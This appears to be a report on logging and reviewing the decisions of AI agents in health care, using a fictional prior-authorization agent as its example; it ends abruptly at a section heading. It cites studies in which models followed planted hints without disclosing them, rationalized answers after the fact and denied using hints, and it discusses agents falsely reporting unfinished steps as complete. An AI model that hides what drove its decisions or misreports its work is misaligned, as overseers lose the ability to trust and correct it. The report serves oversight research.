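# Recording the decisions of AI agents in health care: what to log, how to analyse it, and when it justifies more autonomy

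## AI agents in health care and the records hospitals already keep

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through several steps and can act in other systems as well as produce text. In health care, these systems are mostly the electronic health record (EHR), which holds patients' charts, and the portals of insurers and pharmacies. Hospitals, insurers and clinics have begun to give agents tasks that end in an action, such as placing an order in the chart or sending a form to an insurer. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) catalogued commercial and experimental agents and found early use concentrated in administration. Most of the agents in the catalogue, including all three products for insurance approvals, are in the lowest of four tiers of evidence, which is for systems without a peer-reviewed evaluation.

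A hospital that lets an AI agent act on its behalf will eventually have to explain something the agent did. Hospitals already keep detailed logs of who opens and changes a patient's chart, mainly to hold people accountable for how they handle patient data. These logs omit most of what a reviewer would need to judge an agent's decision.

### Scores, drafts and agents

Suppose a patient asks to renew a prescription for a blood-pressure drug. A risk score would only give the physician a number, such as the probability that the patient's kidney function will decline. A drafting tool would write the renewal for the physician to correct and sign. An agent would handle the request itself. It would look up the last visit and the latest laboratory results, check for drug interactions, and decide whether to renew the prescription or pass the case to a clinician. If it renews, it would send the prescription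 to the pharmacy and check that it arrived. Utah has piloted prescription renewal by AI.

The administrative counterpart is prior authorization, the approval that an insurer requires before it will pay for certain treatments. A score would estimate the chance of a denial, and a drafting tool would write the letter of medical necessity. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) describe an agent that could instead watch for orders that need authorization, pull the supporting documents, check the insurer's criteria, submit the request, track its status and ask for help if the request stalls. Their October 2026 article opens a joint series by the EHR Association, a trade body of companies that make these record systems, and the physician committee of HIMSS, a professional society for health information technology. They distinguish an agent by its loop of planning, acting, observing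 the result and adjusting, which it repeats until it finishes the task, hands it over or stops.

A product's name doesn't reliably show which of these a hospital has bought. In February 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review's *CIOs weigh opportunity and risk of embedded EHR AI* reported, Oracle Health extended its Clinical AI Agent to automatically create orders for tests, prescriptions and referrals. Two days later Epic released a tool that drafts notes and suggests orders. The catalogue by Xu and colleagues also lists a transcription scribe among its agents. A more useful test is whether the output affects the patient even if nobody reads it. A prescription renewal does, because it still reaches the pharmacy, but a draft does not.

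Accuracy is also a weaker measure for an agent than for a score. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, count a task as failed if the agent makes the right diagnosis but fails to order the confirming test or inform the clinician. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluation has to move from the single model to the whole sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions.

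### Tasks, decisions and the records of them

A task is a defined, repeated piece of work with a start, an end and a test of completion. A prior-authorization request, for example, starts when a physician places an order that needs approval. The hospital chooses whether it ends when the insurer confirms receipt or when the insurer's answer reaches the care team. Either way, the test of completion must rely on something other than the agent's own output. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) is a Duke University design for a software layer that checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. It treats generated text as an explanation and never as evidence that the work is complete. The evidence it requires is confirmation from the receiving system or person, which it calls closure.

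A decision is a point in a task where the agent chooses one option, and a task usually contains several decisions. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a diagnostic system, Decision2Care, in which every decision is a choice from a set of named options. For a prior-authorization request, the options might be to submit it, ask for a missing document, or escalate the case to a person.

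Four kinds of record can describe the same request:

| Record | What it is | For one prior-authorization request |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Data that a system emits automatically about what it does while it runs | Start time of each step, tools called, errors, software version |
| Audit log | The conventional record of which user or system touched which patient record, and when | The agent's account opened the chart at 09:14 |
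| Decision record | The structured record of one agent decision: what it knew, proposed and did, under which rules, who reviewed it and what followed | Why the agent chose to submit, and what the insurer answered |
| Trace | The linked sequence of all steps that belong to one task, joined by a shared identifier | Everything from the physician's order to the insurer's reply |

The word "trace" comes from cloud software, where engineers follow one request as it passes through many servers. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) applies the same method to AI agents, using a trace to reconstruct how an agent reached a decision. The trace may connect the prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, policy checks and handoffs that led to an action.

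### Autonomy by task

How much an agent is allowed to do without a person is separate from what it is able to do. Wu and colleagues adapt the levels of driving automation into three levels for agents. In shadow mode, the agent drafts decisions on real cases, but nobody carries them out. In approval mode, a person must approve each action the agent proposes before it runs. Under bounded autonomy, the agent acts without case-by-case approval, within a defined task and limits.

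Wu and colleagues' design grants a level of autonomy to a type of task, in a particular version of the workflow, on a particular hospital unit, and never to a product. The same agent could check the status of pending requests under bounded autonomy, submit new ones in approval mode and handle prescription renewals only in shadow mode. Bounded autonomy is reserved for low-risk administrative actions, and high-risk clinical orders stay drafts until an authorized clinician signs them. If near-misses or delays accumulate, an automatic circuit breaker lowers the level and sends the remaining work to people. The design is a proof of concept and has not run in live care.

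Dinc and Ardic set limits on which patients and situations an agent may handle, which actions it may take, and how much risk is acceptable. For example, an agent that watches patients after surgery may retrieve laboratory results and assess trends by itself, but it must consult a clinician before it changes a dose or orders a scan. In *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, Kallur summarizes the association's non-binding framework of 13 October 2026. Under it, providers should first identify the AI's task and then define which actions it may take. Its central principle is that authority "should be earned through evidence".

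This report uses a fictional hospital with invented numbers as its running example. The hospital's agent handles 1,000 prior-authorization requests a month. It submits 800 to insurers and escalates 200 to the hospital's authorization staff, for example because a document is missing or the insurer's criteria are ambiguous. In approval mode, a staff member reads and approves each of the 800 before it is submitted, but under bounded autonomy no one does.

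### What a conventional audit log contains

Every certified EHR in the United States must keep an audit log of when users view, edit or print any part of a patient record (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022, *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*). The technical standard behind this requirement, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Audit and Disclosure Logs*, requires the log to record the user, the patient, the date and time, and the type of activity, such as creating, modifying or deleting an entry. The federal certification text, *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025), also requires the log to record changes to users' privileges and the technology to be able to detect alterations to the log.

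The official clarifications to *auditable events and tamper resistance* require enough detail for a forensic reconstruction of the sequence of changes to a chart. They also state that a "user" can be a software program. An agent's activity can therefore appear in the log like any other user's, if the hospital gives the agent its own account rather than running it under an employee's login.

*Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes sample rows from an Epic system at a large academic medical center. Each row has only four fields: a worker's identifier, a patient's identifier, an action such as "chart review medications tab selected", and the time to the second. The action types include refilling a medication. Four months in one neonatal intensive care unit produced 2,840,249 such actions on the charts of 382 patients,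 about 7,400 per patient.

For one of the 800 requests that the fictional hospital's agent submits, a scan of the lower back, an invented log in the same format might read:

| User | Patient | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AGENT | 4417 | Order viewed | 09:14:02 |
| PA-AGENT | 4417 | Chart review notes | 09:14:03 |
| PA-AGENT | 4417 | Chart review medications | 09:14:05 |
| PA-AGENT | 4417 | Document exported | 09:14:09 |
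| PA-AGENT | 4417 | Authorization status changed to "submitted" | 09:14:31 |

This is enough for its original purpose. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* lists the questions that one widely used audit-trail profile was written to answer: which patients' records a given user opened, which users opened a given patient's record, and which logins failed. The same data is useful to lawyers. The *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* points out that a log can establish whether someone changed an entry after the fact, or whether a clinician saw an important note at once or hours later.

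### Four questions the log leaves open

Suppose the insurer pays for this scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy, and it refuses the request a week later. The authorization staff want to know what went wrong.

They would start by establishing what information the agent had. The log shows that the agent's account opened the notes at 09:14:03, but it does not contain the text that reached the model, which might have been the whole chart or only the three latest notes. Staff cannot find out by opening the chart now, because it has changed since. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, a study that used logs to work out what physicians did after opening an alert, lists its two main challenges as recovering a historical snapshot of the EHR and interpreting log entries that lacked clear documentation.

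Even a perfect list of the documents an agent opened does not show how much each one mattered. With the richer record in Decision2Care, reviewers could re-run a decision with one test result removed or replaced and see how the diagnosis and its confidence changed. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* reports that in every case where the agent held on to a wrong diagnosis, the audit traced the rise in confidence to a single imaging report whose wording the agent had taken as the diagnosis. A conventional log would have one row for that report, in the same form as every other row.

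Staff also need to know which version of the insurer's criteria the agent used. The criteria usually sit outside the EHR, and insurers revise them, so the six-week requirement may have been new that month. An audit log has no field for the version of the criteria or of the software. *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), advice to health care providers from the British law firm Weightmans, warns that after a death a provider may have to identify, possibly years later, which product it used, which version was running and what influence it had on later decisions.

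Dinc and Ardic want audit trails to include the options that an agent evaluated and rejected. In the example, the agent may have considered escalating the request because the physiotherapy dates were unclear, then submitted it anyway, which would suggest a badly set threshold. If it never noticed the dates, the fault lies in how it reads notes. The log would contain the same five rows in either case. Chart access logs are even less informative about the 200 escalated cases, because they may show only that the agent opened a chart and left it, whether it deliberately handed the case over or crashed.

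Finally, the record doesn't show whether the action took effect. Its last row reads "submitted", which is only a change of status in the hospital's own system. The insurer's portal may have accepted the form, dropped an attachment or timed out. Wu and colleagues consider false completion, in which a partly executed step is reported as complete, likely enough that they made it one of the five faults they injected when testing their checks.

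A hospital could try to infer some of the answers from timing and context, as researchers have done with clinicians for years, but their experience is discouraging. The analyst has to guess whether a physician who viewed laboratory results was reviewing the chart or answering a patient's message, and whether the physician spent a three-minute gap reading or away from the computer. Of the 102 studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, only eight reported validating their measures.

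### When the record becomes the supervision

Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that hospitals need better records because an AI agent works too quickly for a supervisor to observe it as they would a person. With agents, they write, "the record itself becomes the supervision mechanism". Because a risky path can still lead to a good outcome, they want hospitals to study the steps an agent takes as well as its results, especially early on. They think much of the technical groundwork is already in place, since practically every certified product has audit logging. However, they think the logs need to show the sequence of an agent's steps rather than single entries about who accessed which chart.

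The premise about speed is right for large deployments. In bench tests on synthetic and retrospective data, the system built by Wu and colleagues processed up to 66 transactions a minute, too many for any reviewer to follow live. The premise fits the fictional hospital less well, because at the roughly 25 seconds each test transaction took, 1,000 requests a month come to about seven hours of computing. One employee could watch all of that in a working day, though probably without understanding much of it. The hospital doesn't watch mainly because of the cost, as Roberts and Kowalczyk concede when they remark that avoiding the review was the whole point of building the agent. Their conclusion also holds if the obstacle is cost.

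Keeping a record is not enough to supervise an agent, because someone has to read it, and reading it afterwards cannot recall a request the agent has already sent. Wu and colleagues therefore check an action before the agent takes it and log the verdict at the same time, so the check itself produces the record. Roberts and Kowalczyk would also control which tools an agent may call, which systems it may write to, and what must trigger an escalation. An evaluation they cite gives reason for these controls. In long health care workflows, including prior authorization, agents completed the task from end to end only a fraction of the time and did even worse when they had to repeat it.

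They worry about a denial that arrives a week after a submission nobody reviewed. They ask who is responsible for it and whether the care team will learn of it in time to act. Neither question can be answered from the fictional hospital's audit log, because the last row for patient 4417 still reads "submitted".

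## What to record for each decision

Someone who reopens the request for patient 4417 a month later will want to know what happened, what information the agent had, who had authorized it to act, whether the same thing would happen again, and whether the request worked. These questions are a good guide to which fields a decision record needs. The hospital probably doesn't need to store a field if nobody can name an analysis that needs it.

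*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) offers a stricter form of this test. It starts from the claim an auditor wants to check, which must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails because it specifies none of these. "Every scan request that the agent submitted in March met the insurer's criteria" could pass once it includes the version of the criteria. If the hospital did not record which version applied to each request, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

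### Published starting points

The main published example for health care is the schema of Duke's ClinGuard. Wu and colleagues list its fields and write out one full record, for a patient moving from hospital to a skilled nursing facility. They tested ClinGuard on synthetic patients and on retrospective data from MIMIC-IV-FHIR, a research database of real hospital records, but not in live care. None of the 674 transactions in their main test reached approval, partly because the data lacked forms that the rules required, so the fields that describe a completed action are largely untested. Prior authorization is only a planned extension. Three of the five authors have an interest in the design's success because they are inventors on a provisional US patent application that Duke filed on 6 April 2026.

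More general guidance comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. They define reasoning traces as records of how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. The guidance applies to any industry and does not specify individual data fields.

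The two lists overlap less than one might expect:

| Content | Wu and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pointers to the data, time and hash | Inputs |
| Rules | Versions of policies and the result of each check | Not on the logging list |
| Tool calls | No separate field for calls and results | Calls, parameters and outputs |
| Alternatives | Options with coded reasons for rejecting them | Rejected plans, within the reasoning trace |
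| Written reasoning | Reason codes, no raw reasoning | Reasoning traces |
| Authority | Autonomy level, risk tier and sign-offs | A separate principle on identity and authorization |
| Result | Execution status and a link to outcome measures | Outcomes |

The fields below combine ClinGuard's list, which leaves out what the insurer's portal returned to the agent, with the Singapore list, which leaves out the version of the rule the software checked. They also include a few fields missing from both. Hospitals can record them in an existing file format. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed formats with published specifications and found a clinical one that extends AuditEvent, the audit record in FHIR, the common standard for exchanging health data.

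### The case, the trigger and the input

A record needs one identifier for the whole task and another for each attempt at a step. In the tests of ClinGuard, 656 of the 674 transactions went through revision, and the average was about two and a half rounds. Without the task identifier, an analyst would count a request that took three attempts as three requests and get the failure rate wrong. The patient identifier connects the task to the chart, so somebody can later find out whether the patient had the scan. ClinGuard also stores the patient's preferred language and type of insurance, so that the hospital can check whether the agent serves some groups worse than others. Insurance changes, so looking it up later may not give the value at the time of the decision, which the analysis needs.

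The trigger is the event that started the task, recorded with its time. In Wu and colleagues' example record, it is an order to discharge the patient to a nursing facility, at 14:02:11. If each task is linked to its order, the hospital can compare all orders that needed authorization with all tasks and find the orders for which the agent never started a task. Decision records alone can't reveal these cases, because an order that the agent missed has no decision record. The hospital can also measure delay from the trigger's time.

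The input, which should be the text that reached the model, is the hardest of these fields to get right. A hospital can keep a full copy, or pointers to the data together with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. ClinGuard's example record uses pointers and a hash. One of its four pointers is a query for the patient's most recent creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Running that query again a month later may return a newer result. The hash would show that the data had changed, but nobody could recover the old value from it.

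*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to agents that write software, sets the useful standard that a decision record must include enough of the agent's input for someone to re-evaluate the choice. Without that input, staff can't re-run the decision on the same data. They also can't tell whether the agent misread a physiotherapy note or the physiotherapist hadn't filed it yet. A pointer to a document is enough if the EHR keeps every old version and the pointer names the version. Otherwise the hospital needs a copy, within the legal limits on storing patient data.

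### Versions and tool calls

Suppose refusals rise from 8% to 14% of the fictional hospital's requests in one month. The vendor may have changed the model, a colleague may have edited the prompt, or the insurer may have tightened its criteria. Unless the records include the versions of the model, prompt and criteria, the hospital can't tell which change caused the rise or estimate whether the problem will recur.

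In each record, ClinGuard includes the versions of the policies it applied, and the accompanying ledger entry identifies the exact build of the software that checked the proposal. Its schema has no field for the version of the agent's own model or prompt, although Wu and colleagues say that replacing the model requires a new recorded component version. This gap matters more in practice than it did in their tests, which used a single model throughout. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, fills part of the gap with hashes of the agent's software, its tools and any packages it had loaded. A product name is a poor substitute for a recorded version because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, one display name may cover different model versions and different sets of permissions.

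Thresholds need versions as well. If the hospital lowers the confidence at which the agent may submit a request, the agent will behave differently even with the same model and prompt. The record format also changes over time, so *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) requires every record to include its schema version. Otherwise an analyst who finds an empty field can't tell whether the agent had nothing to put there or the field did not exist yet.

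For each tool call, the record should contain the tool's name, the parameters, the result or error, and the start and end times. The result or error matters because an agent can draw the same conclusion from an empty search and a failed one. If the agent asks for physiotherapy notes and gets none, it may have searched the wrong dates, the chart may contain no notes, or the EHR may have timed out. Each has a different remedy. The record should also include retries, even if the screen that staff use hides them.

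*Agent Flight Recorder* records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran. This exposes errors in the software between them, such as a connector that swaps the day and month in a date. The audit pattern in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) has separate entries for the start of an action and for an error. A start entry with no matching end suggests a crash. This answers one of the questions about the 200 escalated cases that could not be answered from the conventional log.

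### Evidence, alternatives and uncertainty

The evidence field contains the passages the agent cites for each claim, whereas the input contains everything the agent received. Citations let a reviewer check a claim such as "five weeks of physiotherapy" against one sentence in one note instead of searching the whole input, which would take too long for a few hundred cases. ClinGuard stores the source and its version, the strength of the evidence, the patients it applies to and the time of retrieval, and rejects any claim that lacks a pointer to a source.

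Wu and colleagues' example record lists two nursing facilities as alternatives that the agent considered. The agent rejected one because nobody had verified that it could provide the care, and the other because it was outside the patient's insurance network. Each reason has a code as well as a description, so a hospital could count how often insurance networks, rather than medical needs, ruled out a facility. That count would be hard to get from free text.

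To record uncertainty, a hospital needs to log a number or category, the method that produced it, and the threshold in force. When ClinGuard interprets unstructured notes, it marks anything below a default confidence of 0.9 as "unknown" and sends it back for revision or to a person. Wu and colleagues describe this cutoff as a conservative starting value that they have not yet calibrated on hospital data. To calibrate it, a hospital would check whether the agent is right in about nine out of ten cases where it reports 0.9, which requires a record of the confidence as well as the final choice. The method matters because a confidence score that the model gives its own answer may behave very differently from one that a separate classifier computes.

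### Authority, action and outcome

The record should include the autonomy level at which the agent acted. Otherwise, an analyst will mix requests that a person approved with requests that nobody read. The approved requests will probably have fewer errors because staff caught some of them, so mixing the two will make the agent look better than it is without review.

The record should also name an accountable owner. Bengio and colleagues want organizations to be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization. They describe a framework from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, in which an agent acts explicitly on a user's behalf and never impersonates the user. For a prior-authorization request, the record would name the agent's own account, the office it acts for and the person responsible for that office's work. A field that contains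 only "PA-AGENT" won't identify who has to deal with a refusal. If someone reviewed the decision, the record also needs fields about the review.

The action field contains exactly what the agent sent, where it sent it and what status came back. ClinGuard adds any rollback, a later step that reversed the action. If the hospital discovers that the agent attached the wrong document to some requests, it can use this field to find and correct those requests.

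Each record needs a separate field for closure, including when it happened. Without it, a request that the insurer is still considering looks the same as one that the portal lost. ClinGuard's specification for nursing-facility placement gives the facility four hours to acknowledge a referral before the case goes to a case manager. Its worked example stops before that point, with no completed action, closure or outcome. A screening form was missing, so the software returned the proposal for revision. The case manager's sign-off was still pending, and the only action was a draft task.

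The outcome often arrives last, so the record needs a link that staff or software can fill in later without overwriting the original entry. For an authorization request, the outcome might be the insurer's decision, the result of an appeal and the date of the scan. Only this field connects the agent's choices with what happened to the patient, and without it a hospital can measure only speed and volume. An insurer's refusal doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, because insurers also make mistakes.

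### What an agent's written reasoning can prove

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, or a "chain of thought", before they answer. A log needs more than this text to explain a decision, and the published guidance disagrees on whether to keep it at all. Bengio and colleagues include these reasoning traces in their logging list, but *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves them out because they vary between providers and versions, they raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and providers may prohibit customers from logging them.

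The larger problem is that a reasoning trace proves only that the model wrote certain words before it acted. Researchers call a trace faithful only if it also reflects the process that produced the answer. Bengio and colleagues caution, in their principle on making agents understandable, that traces are not always faithful.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They asked each model for an answer and its reasoning, then blanked out the content of one reasoning step at a time and ran the question again. Blanking out a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. In another test, they added a line to the question that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered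 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did.

The 10% figure probably understates how much the reasoning matters, because a model can often work out a missing step from the rest of the question. The result with hints is harder to explain away. A chart can contain similar hints, such as a line in a referral letter stating that the patient meets the insurer's criteria. An agent could base its decision on that line and then write a convincing paragraph about physiotherapy dates instead. Still, the tests used exam questions with a blunt hint and no tools, and newer models have since replaced the three tested.

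Other work suggests that the problem isn't limited to planted hints. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Arcuschin and colleagues that found models rationalizing their answers after the fact on realistic prompts, at rates that varied widely between models. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decision support, found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones, and that models could agree on an answer while their reasoning differed. Asking a model what it relied on is also unreliable. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts earlier research in which models denied seeing a hint they had used.

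However, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, although that comparison tested only one type of hint. Researchers also dispute how faithfulness is measured. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply whose title claims that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is a reasonable objection, since people also leave influences out of honest explanations. A hospital can decide what to store without settling this dispute. Faithfulness varies with the model and the task, so the hospital can't assume that its own agent's reasoning is faithful.

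Written reasoning is still worth keeping for high-risk decisions. It can reveal that the agent misread a date or misunderstood a rule, and reviewers can check such statements against the chart. The record should label it as model-generated text and keep it apart from tool results, which other systems produced. Staff can test whether the physiotherapy note caused the submission by using Decision2Care's method of re-running the decision without the note. They should repeat the test several times, because a model can give different answers to the same input. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* also concludes that only an intervention can show whether the content of an explanation affected the decision, since a checklist just verifies what the explanation contains.

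Some vendors may provide only a summary of the reasoning. The hospital should store that summary exactly as it arrived, label it as a summary, and mark the full text as withheld. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends distinguishing evidence that a policy withholds from evidence that the system never captured, because only the withheld evidence may still exist. The hospital should also keep the model version and the vendor's request number in case it has to ask for more after an incident. It can still record everything it sends to the model and everything the agent does in the hospital's systems, which is enough to re-run a decision while the vendor offers that version. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital's contract should guarantee access to the agent's inputs and tool calls.

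### A complete record for one request

The following invented record is for patient 4417's scan, with the agent working under bounded autonomy. It covers the half-minute in the five-row audit log above, as well as the weeks that followed.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record format | Version 3 |
| Identifiers | Task PA-20817, attempt 1; patient 4417; imaging authorization; English; commercial insurance |
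| Trigger | Physician's order for an MRI scan of the lower back, 3 March 2026, 09:13:58 |
| Input | Full copy of the text that reached the model at 09:14:12: the order, the three latest of 41 notes, the medication list and the insurer's criteria; hash 7be1…c40d |
| Versions | Agent 4.2; the vendor's dated model identifier; prompt 18; portal connector 2.6; threshold set 5; insurer's criteria version 6, which the hospital copied on 24 February |
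| Tool calls | 09:14:02 read order, success; 09:14:03 read notes, limit 3, returned 3; 09:14:05 read medications, returned 4; 09:14:09 export physiotherapy note, success; 09:14:10 look up criteria, returned version 6; 09:14:28 send form to portal, accepted at 09:14:30; 09:14:31 update status in the EHR, success |
| Evidence cited | Physiotherapy note of 2 March: "weekly sessions since 27 January"; criteria version 6, section 2: at least four weeks of physiotherapy |
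| Options | Submit: chosen. Ask for a document: none missing. Escalate: no ambiguity found |
| Uncertainty | 0.94 that the patient meets the criteria, the model's own estimate; threshold 0.90 |
| Written reasoning | Vendor's summary: "Patient has completed the required physiotherapy." Full text withheld by vendor |
| Authority | Bounded autonomy; account PA-AGENT, acting for the authorization office; owner: the office manager, by name; no review before submission |
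| Action | Form, order and physiotherapy note sent to the insurer's portal; exact copy attached; no rollback |
| Closure | Portal receipt at 09:14:30 listing both attachments; insurer's answer reached the ordering clinic on 10 March at 11:20; a nurse acknowledged it at 15:05 |
| Outcome | Insurer refused on 10 March: criteria version 7, in force since 1 March, require six weeks of physiotherapy. Staff resubmitted on 11 March as task PA-21102; insurer approved on 13 March; patient had the scan on 19 March |

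The authorization staff can now find the cause in a few minutes. The hospital's copy of the criteria was out of date. On 3 March the patient had completed five weeks of physiotherapy, which met the old four-week rule but not the new six-week one. The agent read the note correctly and the form was complete, but the agent would have made the same mistake with every similar request. Staff can search for all requests sent since 1 March under version 6 and correct them before more refusals arrive.

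The vendor's summary would have been misleading here. It is true under the old criteria, but a reader who saw only the summary and the refusal might conclude that the agent had misread the note. The confidence of 0.94 is misleading too, because it describes the match with version 6. The record also doesn't explain why nobody had updated the criteria. To find out, the hospital needs to know who updates its copies of insurers' rules and how often.

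### A minimum set and a full set

Not every decision needs the full set of records. The fictional hospital's agent also checks the status of pending requests, and a wrong status usually does little harm if the next check corrects it. Renewing a prescription or requesting chemotherapy carries much more risk. Wu and colleagues' plan for prior authorization puts routine renewals at the low end of the scale and chemotherapy at the high end, so the name of a task is not enough to determine how much to record. The hospital should also use features of the individual case, such as the drug, to decide when to move from the minimum set to the full set.

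The minimum set should favour fields that are small and impossible to recover later. A version number, for example, takes up a few bytes, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it a year later. The evidence for a claim is a lower priority, because staff can often find it again if they still have the input.

| Field | Minimum set, for low-risk tasks | Full set, for high-risk tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and trigger | Task, attempt, patient, triggering event | The same, plus language and insurance type |
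| Input | Pointers and hash | Copy of the text that reached the model |
| Versions | All | All |
| Tool calls | Calls that change something, and all errors | All calls, with parameters and results |
| Evidence | None | The passage behind each claim |
| Alternatives and uncertainty | The choice, and a reason code for any escalation | All options with reasons, confidence and threshold |
| Written reasoning | None | Full text or summary, with a label |
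| Authority | Autonomy level and owner | The same, plus required sign-offs |
| Action and closure | What the agent sent, and the confirmation | The same, plus any rollback |
| Outcome | None; staff can trace it through the identifiers | Link to each later result |

Storage is a weak reason to record less than the full set. In Wu and colleagues' load tests, the model processed about 16,000 tokens per transaction. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 65 kilobytes of text, or 65 megabytes a month for the fictional hospital's 1,000 requests, excluding scanned documents. Their ledger entries, which contain only hashes and references, took up less than 500 bytes each. The effect on speed was also negligible for ClinGuard, although *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* lists slower performance as a drawback of audit trails. With 32 simultaneous clients, writing the entry took a median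 of 9 milliseconds, compared with 27 seconds for the model's processing.

The serious problems with recording too much are data leaks and slower review. Every copy of a chart is another place from which patient data can leak, and Bengio and colleagues note that logs can become targets for attackers because they contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters. ClinGuard's design for safety reports limits the risk by using hashes and version numbers in place of the patient's story. Large records also take longer to read. If a reviewer has to scroll through 41 notes to find one date, the hospital will review fewer cases for the same money.

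Some low-risk cases will go wrong, and a minimum set will give staff too little detail to find out why. The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the full set for a random sample of low-risk tasks, perhaps one in twenty. The software has to draw the sample before the agent starts, because it can't save the original input once the chart has changed. For the other tasks, the software can keep the full record until closure, then delete the extra fields if the agent finished without an error or an escalation. This rule would have deleted the extra fields for patient 4417's request if the hospital had treated it as low-risk and defined closure as the portal's receipt, because the agent finished without an error at 09:14:31 and the refusal came a week later.

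## What to record about human review

When the fictional hospital runs its agent in approval mode, the decision record also has to describe the employee's review of each request, because the hospital will probably rely on this information when it considers letting the agent submit requests alone. An entry such as "approved, 09:22:30" isn't enough, because it would be the same whether the employee compared the request with the chart, skimmed the agent's summary or hurried to clear the queue.

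*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of guidance for academic medical centers, argues that someone who approves an AI-generated order in under five seconds is not exercising meaningful oversight. It predicts that review will get worse as an agent improves, because a clinician who has approved 200 proposals without incident will read the next one less carefully. It therefore warns that a near-zero override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping.

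Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using software that advises them.

### Experiments with known errors

In the experiment closest to an approval queue, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit the drafts before "sending" them, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by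 at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four. In the accompanying survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Experience reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

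Training has a similar limit. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

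Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each answer, which the researchers derived from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

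Other findings are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to be careful. In the randomized trial *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), harm from adopting a wrong AI answer occurred in only 0.2% of AI-assisted observations. But that percentage includes observations in which the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with the two-thirds of faulty drafts that physicians missed. The portal study also used experts on a familiar task, so careless participants probably don't fully explain the problem.

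A hospital cannot assume that these percentages apply to its staff. In the experiments, 22% of the portal drafts and half the advice in the two ChatGPT trials contained errors, far more than a usable agent should make. Reviewers who rarely see an error may be less alert than the participants were. But staff may be more careful than the participants, whose mistakes could not have harmed a real patient. A hospital therefore has to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

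### Fields for the review

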